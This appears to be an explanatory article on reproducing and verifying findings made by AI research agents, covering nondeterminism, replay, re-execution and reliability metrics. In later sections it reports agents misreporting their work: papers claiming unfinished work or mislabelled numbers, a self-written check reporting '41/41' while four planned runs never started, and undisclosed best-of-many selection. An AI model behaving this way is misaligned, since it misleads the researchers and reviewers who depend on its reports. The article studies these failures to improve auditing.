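# Can independent reruns of AI agents verify a scientific claim the agents produced?

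## What it means to reproduce a finding made by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Some agents now carry out whole scientific studies, from choosing a question and downloading data to writing and running the analysis and drafting a paper. Scientists have long checked findings by repeating the work behind them. An agent's finding can be checked the same way, but "repeating the work" can then mean several different kinds of check, and a finding can pass one and fail another.

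In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, for example, Fujimura (2026) let a coding agent choose its own research question and carry it through to a paper. In one attempt, the agent asked whether satellite embeddings help match wetlands with similar water regimes, meaning similar patterns of how long and how often the ground is under water. A satellite embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a neural network, that summarises a year of satellite observations of one patch of ground. The agent took its labels from the US National Wetlands Inventory, built a baseline from public data on terrain, surface water and drainage, and then added the embeddings. Its draft reported that the embeddings improved the matching.

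A reviewing agent, running on another company's model, was given a copy of the draft and its files. It ran the script that regenerates the paper's numbers, and the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. It also refitted the main models and got exactly the archived predictions. By the usual standard for computational work, the finding had been reproduced. But in the research agent's planned control tests, shuffling the embeddings or changing the random seed moved the result as much as the real embeddings did. The research agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim before it saw any results, but it did not apply the rule in the draft's abstract. After the review, it restated its main result to say that an increment attributable to the embeddings "was not established".

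Someone checking the original claim could have rerun the agent's script, as the reviewer did, or read through its log step by step. They could also have given the same agent the same question and data and had it start from scratch, or measured the water themselves without using the agent or its code. Fujimura states plainly that rerunning the agent's code is not an independent implementation and cannot establish that the inventory's labels are right or that the interpretation is valid.

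### What an agent consists of and what it leaves behind

An AI agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A model alone generates text. As Hagar (2026) describes in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, the harness interprets that text, runs the program or web search it calls for, and returns the result for the model to use in its next step. Developers can change an agent's performance by changing only the harness. "The same agent" therefore has to mean the same model in the same harness. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses "agent" in roughly this way in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

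Researchers can't always be sure that a rerun uses the same model, because a company that serves a model over the internet may change it without changing its name.

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the first instruction to the final report. Two runs of the same agent can differ, partly because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Hagar therefore treats a single run as one draw from a distribution, and the wetland paper is one such draw.

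A *trace* is the full record of a run, including every model output, tool call and tool result. (Anthropic also calls it a transcript or trajectory, and calls a run a trial.) Hagar's logging software also saves the standing instructions, the full text in front of the model before each call, the definition of every tool, and each change to a file. A researcher can then see what information the model had at each step instead of guessing it from the final answer.

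An *artefact* is something a run leaves behind that people can check without the agent, such as code, data, a material structure or a proof. The wetland run left its scripts, its archived predictions and a file that lists each claim with its evidence. A run's trace may not match its artefacts. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent's transcript ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but people have to check the database to see whether the reservation exists.

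Outsiders can repeat only as much of an agent's work as the developers' published materials allow. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems, mostly in machine learning, and found that 83% had released code. Only 38% had released execution traces or random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. For most of these systems, an outsider can run the code but cannot follow how the agent wrote it or repeat the run that produced it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends that researchers archive prompts, outputs, timestamps, settings, the versions of the model and software libraries and, for a model served online, the date of access. Rerunning the agent requires most of this information.

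### The definitions that science already has

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives a standard pair of definitions. *Reproducibility* means obtaining consistent results with "the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code; and conditions of analysis". *Replicability* means obtaining consistent results across several studies of the same scientific question, each of which collected its own data.

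To count a result as reproduced, the National Academies expect, in many cases, almost bit-for-bit agreement with the original. Replication is a matter of degree, because two honest measurements of the same thing will differ, so they ask only that the results be consistent within the uncertainty of the system under study.

Other bodies define these words differently, and some have reversed them. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, used "replicability" for work with the original authors' files and "reproducibility" for work that rebuilds everything from scratch. It has since swapped the two terms. According to *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026), repeatability now means the same team using the same setup, reproducibility means a different team using the same setup, and replicability means a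 different team using a different setup. The paper places the FABRIC experiments, which ran published code on different machines, somewhere between reproducibility and replicability, so work can fall between the categories even when no agent is involved.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, distinguished three kinds of reproducibility by what is being reproduced. *Methods reproducibility* requires a report complete enough for another researcher to carry out the same procedures. *Results reproducibility* requires that an independent attempt with those procedures gives the same results. *Inferential reproducibility* requires that researchers draw the same conclusions from the results. A finding can meet one of these standards without meeting another, as happened in the wetland run. The procedures were open, and rerunning the agent's own code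 on the same data reproduced the numbers exactly, though this falls short of an independent attempt. The reviewer then drew a different conclusion from those numbers.

Goodman and his co-authors also warned against using any of these terms as a surrogate for "truth". Goodman made the same point at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Statistical Challenges in Assessing and Fostering the Reproducibility of Scientific Results* (2016). On this account, reproducibility is an operational step towards certainty, not the goal itself.

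### An investigator that anyone can start again

These schemes all assume that the investigator is a person and is not part of what gets repeated. A second researcher can obtain the first one's data and code, but cannot have the first researcher redo the study with no memory of it. An AI agent is software, so anyone with access to the model, harness and instructions can run it again from the same starting point. In Fujimura's study, a run took between 6.5 and 11.7 working hours to reach a draft, using one laptop and hosted models.

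Suppose someone gives the wetland question to the same agent a second time, with the same data and an empty memory. The agent will write new code. Under the National Academies' definitions, this is neither reproducibility, because the code differs, nor replicability, because nobody has collected new data. The Computing Machinery scheme uses whether the team is the same as a criterion, which is ambiguous here. If a laboratory in Tokyo runs the agent first and a laboratory in Lagos runs it again, the names on the paper differ, but the same software made the analytic choices both times.

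Goodman's scheme is similarly ambiguous about what the "method" is. A second run repeats the method exactly if the method is the instruction the agent received, but may well use a different method if the term refers to the analysis the agent then chose. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, locate the difficulty in the second reading. They argue that one can repeat a conventional computational experiment by running its code, whereas repeating an agent's discovery means repeating a whole "discovery trajectory" of choices that depend on chance and context.

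The nearest human precedent is the many-analyst study, in which several teams test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. Such teams have reached conflicting conclusions. But the teams have different members with different training, so these studies do not show how much one analyst's results would vary if they repeated the analysis from scratch.

Anyone rerunning an agent also has to decide where the task begins. Fujimura's five reported runs used the same agent and, apart from a version label and a run number, the same instructions to find its own question. The runs produced five different questions, including the screening of tree-cover change, the probability that several places exceed a temperature threshold together, and the diversity of Swiss crops. All five runs repeated the same task, but the other four cannot check the wetland claim because none of them tested it. To check a claim,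 one has to give the agent the question at the start. It takes some judgement to decide how much else (the dataset, the baseline, the measure of success) belongs to the question and how much the agent should be free to choose again.

### Four kinds of repetition

A *replay* steps through a trace using its recorded model outputs and tool results, so no model generates anything new. Someone replaying the wetland run can see which plans the agent committed before its experiments and when each result came in. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses "replay" more broadly to mean any repeated execution under a stated configuration, including those in which the model generates new outputs.

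*Re-execution* means running the saved code again on the saved data, without the agent. The reviewer did this with the wetland paper, and the National Academies call it reproducibility. When a study is about language models, their saved outputs are the data. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of language models that receive their own output as input, comes with 3.3 gigabytes of recorded responses from 37 experiments. Readers who want to reproduce the published numbers are meant to use these recordings. Generating the responses again tests whether the same protocol gives comparable outcomes with the models that providers currently offer.

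A *fresh rerun* starts the same agent again on the same task and inputs, with new randomness. The agent must not see the earlier run. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes tests for research into the inner workings of neural networks, includes a test in which the same model tries to reproduce reported results in a new session. The model is not allowed to see the original report, because a model that has read the conclusions might copy them or work backwards from them.

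Khatchadourian describes a design between replay and fresh rerun, in which the model generates new answers but the tools return the results recorded in the first run. This removes differences caused by changes in what the tools return, such as a web page that has changed since the first run. The experimenter also needs a rule for tool calls that the agent did not make in the first run, because they have no recorded result.

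*Independent re-derivation* means reaching the claim again by a route that does not share the first route's likely sources of error, for example with new code, data or methods. Independence comes in degrees. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, ran two experiments with 20 published papers on a large US cancer registry. In the first, they gave an agent each paper and the registry data and had it write code to recover the results. It recovered 77.4% of 2,190 separate claims, counting a number as recovered if it was within 5% of the published one. In the second, the agent received only the research question and the data, chose its own analysis, and wrote a report, which the researchers compared with the paper's conclusions. The second experiment is a partial re-derivation, because the code is new and the method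 may be, but any mistake in the registry would carry over into the agent's results.

Shared errors are easy to miss. In another of Fujimura's runs, on Swiss crops, a critic model flagged that the planned study would calibrate and validate against the same classified map, so both steps would share the map's errors. The agent switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer then found that one database of declarations supplied both the truth and the labels for the audit. Automated laboratories can have the same problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a robot can repeat a systematic error very precisely, and that one software defect can lead several laboratories to the same spurious result. It proposes varying the equipment, the implementation and the location.

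| | Model outputs | Code | Data | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Fixed, as recorded | Fixed, not run again | Fixed | Not called | Fixed |
| Re-execution | None needed, or saved outputs used as data | Fixed, run again | Fixed | Not called | Fixed |
| Fresh rerun | New | New, written by the agent | Same inputs, though anything the agent fetches may have changed | Same model in the same harness | Same instruction; the agent may choose another analysis |
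| Independent re-derivation | New, or none | New | New where possible | Different, or people instead | Different where possible |

### Four things that "verify" can mean

A person who has "verified" an agent's finding may mean only that the agent *did the work its paper describes*, such as downloading the data, fitting the models and running the controls. Replay can help check this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that close analysis of stored reasoning, intermediate data and code could expose incompetent or even fraudulent conduct by agents. How much a replay can establish depends on how the work was recorded. In the logs that Khatchadourian analysed, the software filled in a default label whenever it could not find a decision in the model's answer, and nothing in the logs distinguishes those defaults from the agent's decisions.

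The person may instead mean that *the computation gives the reported number*. Re-execution checks this. Of the four questions, this one has the clearest answer, since two files either match or do not. All five of Fujimura's drafts passed this check.

Reproducing a finding can also mean showing that *the conclusion is stable across runs*. Fresh reruns can test this, but the result depends on whether one compares the agent's decisions or the steps it took to reach them. Khatchadourian gave agents simulated problems with financial data and ran each case several times. One agent, built on the model Claude Sonnet 4, was fairly stable in its decisions, reaching the same one in all three runs on 84% of cases. It called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

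The chance that all runs agree also depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, or 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is the same in both cases, but eight runs give it more chances to produce different answers. For a scientific conclusion, researchers also have to decide what counts as the same conclusion, whether that is the direction of an effect, its size within some margin, or the sentence in the abstract.

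Finally, "verify" may mean showing that *the claim is true*. Independent re-derivation tests this most directly, because it changes the things that could have made the first result wrong. The National Academies illustrate the difference between stability and truth with arrows on a target. A tight cluster in the outer ring is precise but inaccurate, and an archer who cannot see the bull's eye cannot tell it from a tight cluster in the middle. Fresh reruns measure how tightly the results cluster. How much their agreement should raise confidence in the claim depends on how likely the runs are to make the same mistakes.

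For the wetland claim, the reviewer's re-execution answered the question about the computation. Fujimura's paper reports no rerun of the agent on the wetland question and no measurement of water in the field. The agent's own control tests removed the support for the claim but did not show that it was false. The embeddings may still help to match wetlands, but the study gives no good reason to think that they do.

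## Why two runs of the same agent differ

A rerun often diverges from the first run within a few words, partly because language models pick their words with some randomness. But runs also differ when researchers turn that randomness off. The arithmetic on the servers can vary between requests, companies sometimes change a model or harness without renaming it, and the web pages and software that an agent uses change too.

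### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how much room the draw leaves to chance. If token *i* has the score *z*_i and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

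*p*_i = exp(*z*_i / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *T*)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 84% and 16%, and at 2 about 60% and 40%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of choosing at random.

The draws come from a random-number generator that starts from a seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the model produces the same tokens again. In principle, a researcher can make a model repeat its output by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed. Both methods rely on the model computing the same scores each time.

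### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. If a machine keeps three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In ordinary double precision, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a demonstration in which adding eight numbers that should total exactly zero in different random orders gave 102 different results.

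A model's scores come from a great many such sums. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got the same answer every time, down to the last bit. The lab found that the variation mostly isn't caused by the GPU's many cores working in parallel and possibly finishing in a different order each time, which is how engineers had commonly explained it.

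The number of requests that the server handles together does change. To save time, a server groups requests from different users into a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. Someone who sends the same request twice can't control how many other people are using the server, so the additions may happen in a different order the second time. The resulting rounding differences in the scores are tiny and usually don't matter, but they can change which token comes first when two have almost the same score.

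To see how often this happens, the company asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common full answer appeared only 78 times.

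The fix was to rewrite three operations in the model (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first fixed version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step.

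Later that month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built the method into their software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The developers also tested prompts of different lengths in randomly composed batches. In normal mode, 50 trials of one prompt gave up to 18 different outputs, while in the new mode every prompt gave only one output.

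By late 2026, anyone running an open model on suitable hardware could get this kind of repeatability, but they had to turn it on. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, both leave the feature off by default. vLLM's developers still label it beta and warn that it may reduce speed. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which they have verified it, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

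Two laboratories can still get different outputs if their hardware differs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the GPUs can change a model's responses even when it always picks the top-scoring token. The effect is especially large in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) presents operations that fix one part of this problem by giving bit-identical results however many GPUs share the model.

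SGLang's mode also works above temperature zero, using a seed for each request. A laboratory can therefore keep random sampling and still recreate a run's model outputs exactly, if the tools return the same results. This doesn't test whether the conclusion is stable, because it repeats the same random draw. To test stability, the laboratory has to use several seeds, which it can record so that others can recreate each run.

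### Models and surroundings that change between runs

Most people who use the strongest models reach them through a company's interface and name the model they want in each request. Some names always refer to the same *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. Others are *aliases*, which the company can reassign to a newer model.

The model behind OpenAI's alias chat-latest changes by design. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it in June, August and October 2026. Google has similar aliases, which switch automatically to each new stable model, according to Google Cloud. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer described trying to find out which model was behind one alias. The interface returned only the alias, so the customer sent seven prompts at temperature zero and compared the answers with those of two known models. Five answers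 matched one model exactly and four matched the other. A test like this cannot identify the model, because the same model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

A fixed model name gives more protection, but not complete protection. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model's full identifier will never change. But it may still change the surrounding software, including the safety classifiers, the sampling logic and the router that directs requests, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly. OpenAI made a larger correction on September 25, 2026, when it fixed an error in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna received images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that used GPT-6 Sol to read a chart on September 24 and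 again on September 26 might have read it differently for this reason alone.

Harnesses change as well. Since September 2026, OpenAI has offered to run the harness for its customers. In a long run, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the rest fits in the model's input. On October 30, OpenAI changed the default so that compaction happens in the background while the agent keeps working. A customer who relied on the default and repeated an October experiment in November was, strictly speaking, using a different agent.

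Runs can also differ because of changes in the agent's environment. A web page may have new content, and a search engine may rank its results differently. The latest version of a statistics package may have different default settings from the version an agent installed a month earlier. If a program finishes just before the time limit in one run but exceeds it in the next, the second agent gets an error message instead of a result and may try another method. Researchers can prevent many of these differences by saving copies of web pages, using the same package versions and limiting computation in steps instead of minutes.

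### How an early difference grows

A language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so one changed token alters the probabilities of every token after it. Even a very small chance of diverging at each token adds up over a long text. If two runs had a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token, they would have about a 37% chance of still being identical after 1,000 tokens and less than a 0.01% chance after 10,000.

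In a chat, two runs may differ only in phrasing. An agent acts on what it writes, though, so a different phrase can lead to a different search or command. That search or command then returns different information, which the agent uses to decide what to do next. In a data analysis, the runs may end with different but defensible statistical models.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much runs of the same agent differ on programming tasks. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, with automated tests that decide whether the agent has solved each one. The study combined three open models with two harnesses and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the model's recommended temperature. It ran all 500 tasks ten times under each of these 12 conditions, for a total of 60,000 runs.

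The best and worst of the ten repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, depending on the condition. Results on single tasks vary more than this gap suggests, because much of that variation cancels out in an average over 500 tasks. The gap is as large as many of the improvements that developers report. By the paper's calculation, detecting a true improvement of two points would typically take about nine repetitions per agent, and detecting one point would take 36.

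Results still varied between runs at temperature zero. In one harness, the model Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature zero also cut the average success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in the smaller of the two harnesses. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more repeatable may therefore make it less successful without making it repeatable.

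Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which pairs of runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the smaller harness, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. The runs generally split within the first 1% of their length. The wording may differ well before the agents' actions do, since two runs can begin with different sentences and then run the same command.

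One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how a difference in wording can lead to different actions. The task was to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. The paper attributes the opposite outcomes to the early split. That is plausible, but one pair can't establish it, because either run might have gone wrong later for another reason. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each of the two sentences and compare the success rates.

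### Where variation enters in research agents

*Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to that kind of test. A deep research agent answers a question by searching the web repeatedly and writing a report with citations. The paper models the agent's work as a *Markov decision process*, a standard description of a system whose probability of moving to each next state depends only on its current state and the action it takes.

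The state here is a list of possible findings, each marked 1 if the evidence so far supports it and 0 if not. Every entry starts at 0. In each step, the agent writes a search query, summarises the documents the search engine returns, and reasons about the summary to update the list. Any of these three actions can introduce randomness. The search engine could add more, so the researchers used one designed to return the same results for the same query and did all their runs within 50 hours.

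To measure variation, they represented each report as a vector and calculated the total variance across runs. For final answers this has a simple meaning: it is the probability that two runs give different answers. If *X*_t is the agent's state after step *t*, the variance after the next step splits into two parts:

TV(*X*_t+1) = TV(E[*X*_t+1 | *X*_t]) + E[TV(*X*_t+1 | *X*_t)]

The variation at each step has two parts. The first is inherited from earlier steps and would remain even if the agent added no more randomness. The second is introduced at the current step and can be divided among the query, the summary and the update. Calculating these terms exactly is infeasible because it would require averaging over every course the agent might take. The researchers instead raised the temperature for one activity at one step, kept it at zero everywhere else, and observed how much the final reports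 varied. They did this for 20 questions, with ten runs each.

Early randomness mattered more. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 in the first step, two runs gave different answers about 55% of the time, averaged over the three activities, compared with 35% when they raised it only in the third step. Of the three activities, updating the list (the inference stage) contributed most. Averaged over all the paper's settings, answers differed 49% of the time with randomness in the updates, 45% in the summaries and 41% in the queries. The researchers tested one model on 20 questions. The effect of timing is fairly convincing, but the ranking of the activities could easily change in another study.

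The reports also differed more in their findings (average variance 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in their citations (0.44). Runs often cited the same sources but drew different findings from them. Saving copies of the web pages would not remove this disagreement.

Zhai and colleagues then tried to make an agent more consistent. They required summaries and reasoning to follow a fixed format, and in the early steps they kept only search queries that several independent attempts had in common. On 20 harder questions with a larger model, the probability that two runs gave different answers fell from 62% to 38%, while accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. After the changes, two runs therefore agreed 62% of the time, but both could be right at most 36% of the time, so at least 26% of the pairs agreed on something other than the correct answer.

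### Success at least once and success every time

When an agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others, a single success rate hides how reliable it is. Researchers therefore use two further measures. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*

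If an agent solves a task half the time, the probability that at least one of three independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The probability that all three succeed is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The first number matters when someone can recognise a correct result and discard the others, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. The second matters when people will rely on whichever result they happen to get.

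Agents with the same average success rate can differ in how many tasks they solve at least once over several runs and how many they solve every time. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task in any run. Both have an average success rate of 50%. Over three independent runs, the first agent solves 50% of the tasks at least once and the same 50% every time. The second solves, on average, 87.5% at least once and 12.5% every time.

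Researchers have a limited number of runs per task, so Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of *k* of those runs that contain only successes, and pass@k as the share that contain at least one. They then average over tasks. In the larger harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved about 37% of the tasks in some runs and not in others.

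Consistency evidently depends on the harness as well as the model. The paper suggests that stronger agents are more consistent, because Devstral-2, the best model it tested, had a narrower gap in the smaller harness. But in the larger harness, at temperature zero, the same model had the study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 points between one run and five.

Both measures require a way to tell success from failure, which often does not exist for a new scientific claim. In the example with a 50% success rate, three runs would all fail as often as they all succeed. If the failed runs all reached the same wrong conclusion, a reader could not distinguish their agreement from that of three successful runs.

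### What a fixed seed controls

On a company's servers, a seed fixes only the random draws. OpenAI has offered a seed setting in its older Chat Completions interface, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the results as "(mostly) deterministic". Each response includes a code called the system fingerprint, which changes when the company changes its serving configuration. A researcher who saves these codes can rule out comparisons between runs whose codes differ, because those runs used different configurations. OpenAI warns of a small chance that outputs differ even when the codes match. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, describes some variation under the same seed and fingerprint as "not uncommon". Cohere, another model provider, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed.

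Many agents built on newer models lack even this limited control. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user pointed out that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can call tools only through that interface, and it does not accept a custom temperature either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature settings, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5.

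A seed, where one is available, cannot control the batch size, the safety classifiers or the results of a web search. It also cannot bring two runs back together once their texts differ, because the same random numbers then apply to different probabilities. The agent may choose different words and actions from then on.

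## Replaying the trace and running the saved code again

Neither a fixed seed nor a temperature of zero reliably reproduces a run, so anyone who wants to examine the same run twice has to record it. Replaying the record shows how the agent reached its result, and re-executing the saved code shows whether the code produces that result. Neither method can correct an error in the data or the study design.

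### How to record a run and replay it

The harness is the natural place to record a run because everything the model reads or writes passes through it. Before each call to the model, the harness saves the full request, which consists of the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the tool definitions, and the model's name and settings. After the call, it saves the response. If the response contains a tool call, such as a command to fit a regression, the harness runs the command and saves the results, including error messages and any changes to files. It repeats these steps until the agent submits its report.

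To replay the run, the harness starts from a copy of the original files and rebuilds the first request. It then looks up the saved response instead of calling the model. When that response calls a tool, the harness looks up the saved result instead of running the tool. At every step, it can compare the new request with the one in the log. If the two differ, someone has changed the harness, the instructions or the log. The replay should stop there, because the remaining saved responses came from a different conversation.

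A replay doesn't need the original model, so it still works after the company has withdrawn that model. It also comes out the same every time, so ten replays are no more evidence for a conclusion than one. Replays are useful because they let reviewers see which analyses the agent tried and in what order, what it had read when it wrote its plan, and which results it left out of the report.

### How re-execution differs

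To re-execute a finding, a person first installs the same software versions and checks that the data are the same. They move the old output files elsewhere so that they don't mistake an old result for a new one. Then they run the scripts in order and compare the new numbers with those in the paper. If the code uses random numbers, they also need the seeds or a rule for how much difference to accept. In the audit that *ScientistOne* (2026) describes, a language model finds the reported score in the paper, the auditors rerun the evaluation, and an ordinary program checks whether the two scores agree within a tolerance.

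Suppose an agent fits a model, copies the result into its draft, then fixes a bug in the script and forgets to update the draft. Re-execution gives a different number from the one in the draft. Replaying the trace doesn't recompute the result, but it shows the edit that caused the mismatch. Now suppose the agent tried 30 models and saved only the script for the best one. Re-execution reproduces the reported number exactly but doesn't reveal the other 29 models, which appear only in the trace.

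The two checks need different records:

| What to store | For replay | For re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | All of them, to rebuild each request | None, unless the code itself calls a language model |
| Model identifier, settings and harness version | Needed | None, with the same exception |
| Model outputs and tool results | All of them, in order and with times | Only those that the study uses as data |
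| Code | Every version the agent ran | The final version and the order in which to run it |
| Data | A copy or hash of what the agent read | A full copy, with a hash to confirm it |
| Environment | A description | Package versions, operating system, hardware and seeds |

A hash is a short code computed from the contents of a file. If one character in the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes too, so two laboratories can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same data. This is useful for data too large or too confidential to publish. But a hash cannot recover a lost file or show that the data were correct.

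### Papers that do not match the work behind them

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, measured how often agents' papers contain faults of this kind. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents attempted all 15, with the original paper, code and data and no time limit. They had to submit their code and logs with each paper, and were instructed to make every reported number traceable to a log entry.

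A judging agent built on GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity conditions, and none met all the conditions the scientists had set. In 90 submissions the paper and the code did not match. In 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. A submission failed if it missed a single condition, but this strictness explains little of the result, since 104 would still have failed with a pass mark of 90% of the conditions.

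GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity conditions on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for caution. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, but it passed 12 submissions where the original judge had passed 6. The ranking of the companies looks fairly reliable, much more so than the exact failure rate.

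Alfaqeeh and his co-authors also checked 211 reported results by hand and found no proper support for 53 of them. Only 6 of the 53 were missing from the agent's files altogether. The other 47 were in the files but described something other than what the paper claimed. One paper gave a baseline's score as the score of its new method. Another said a method increased the number of quantum gates by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the agent's files was the number of seconds one step took.

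This complicates re-execution because running the code again regenerates the output files with the same values, so a program that only searches for the reported number will find it. In the two labelled samples, such a search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. A useful check has to establish which run and which quantity each number belongs to. Google Research's *Science One Framework* generalizes this by requiring every claim to have a recorded chain of evidence that actually supports it.

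Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the agent's files. It also tests whether nearby values would have matched equally well. The human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too. So when a program cannot trace a number, someone should look more closely before accusing anyone of making it up.

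Rerunning the code doesn't expose some false statements, even when the paper reports every result correctly. One submission claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The code trains for 320 rounds and gives the same accuracy each time, so a rerun doesn't reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing the text with the code or logs. Automated detectors are getting better at finding errors in papers, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports one that found 99% of the errors in the paper's main test.

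Re-execution can also repeat an omission. In a case that Lee and colleagues describe, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included only one of the sizes. The model then wrote a program that used the launch script's list to check whether the experiments were complete. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. Anyone who reruns these scripts will get "41/41" again. A reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the list with the plan, which is in the trace.

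That requires the plan to be saved. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. The requirements included a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a list of attempts.

### Missing attempts and leaked answers

Ding and colleagues note that an agent's finished manuscript can hide weaknesses such as a result picked afterwards from many attempts. If an agent runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the agent saves only that test, rerunning the saved code will reproduce its p-value exactly without revealing the other 19 tests.

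Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

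A full trace lets a reader count the agent's attempts, but the count does not show whether the best result is real. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) therefore combines a log of the agent's whole search with a test on data the agent did not use in that search. If the best method also does well on the held-back data, its success is less likely to come only from picking the best of many attempts.

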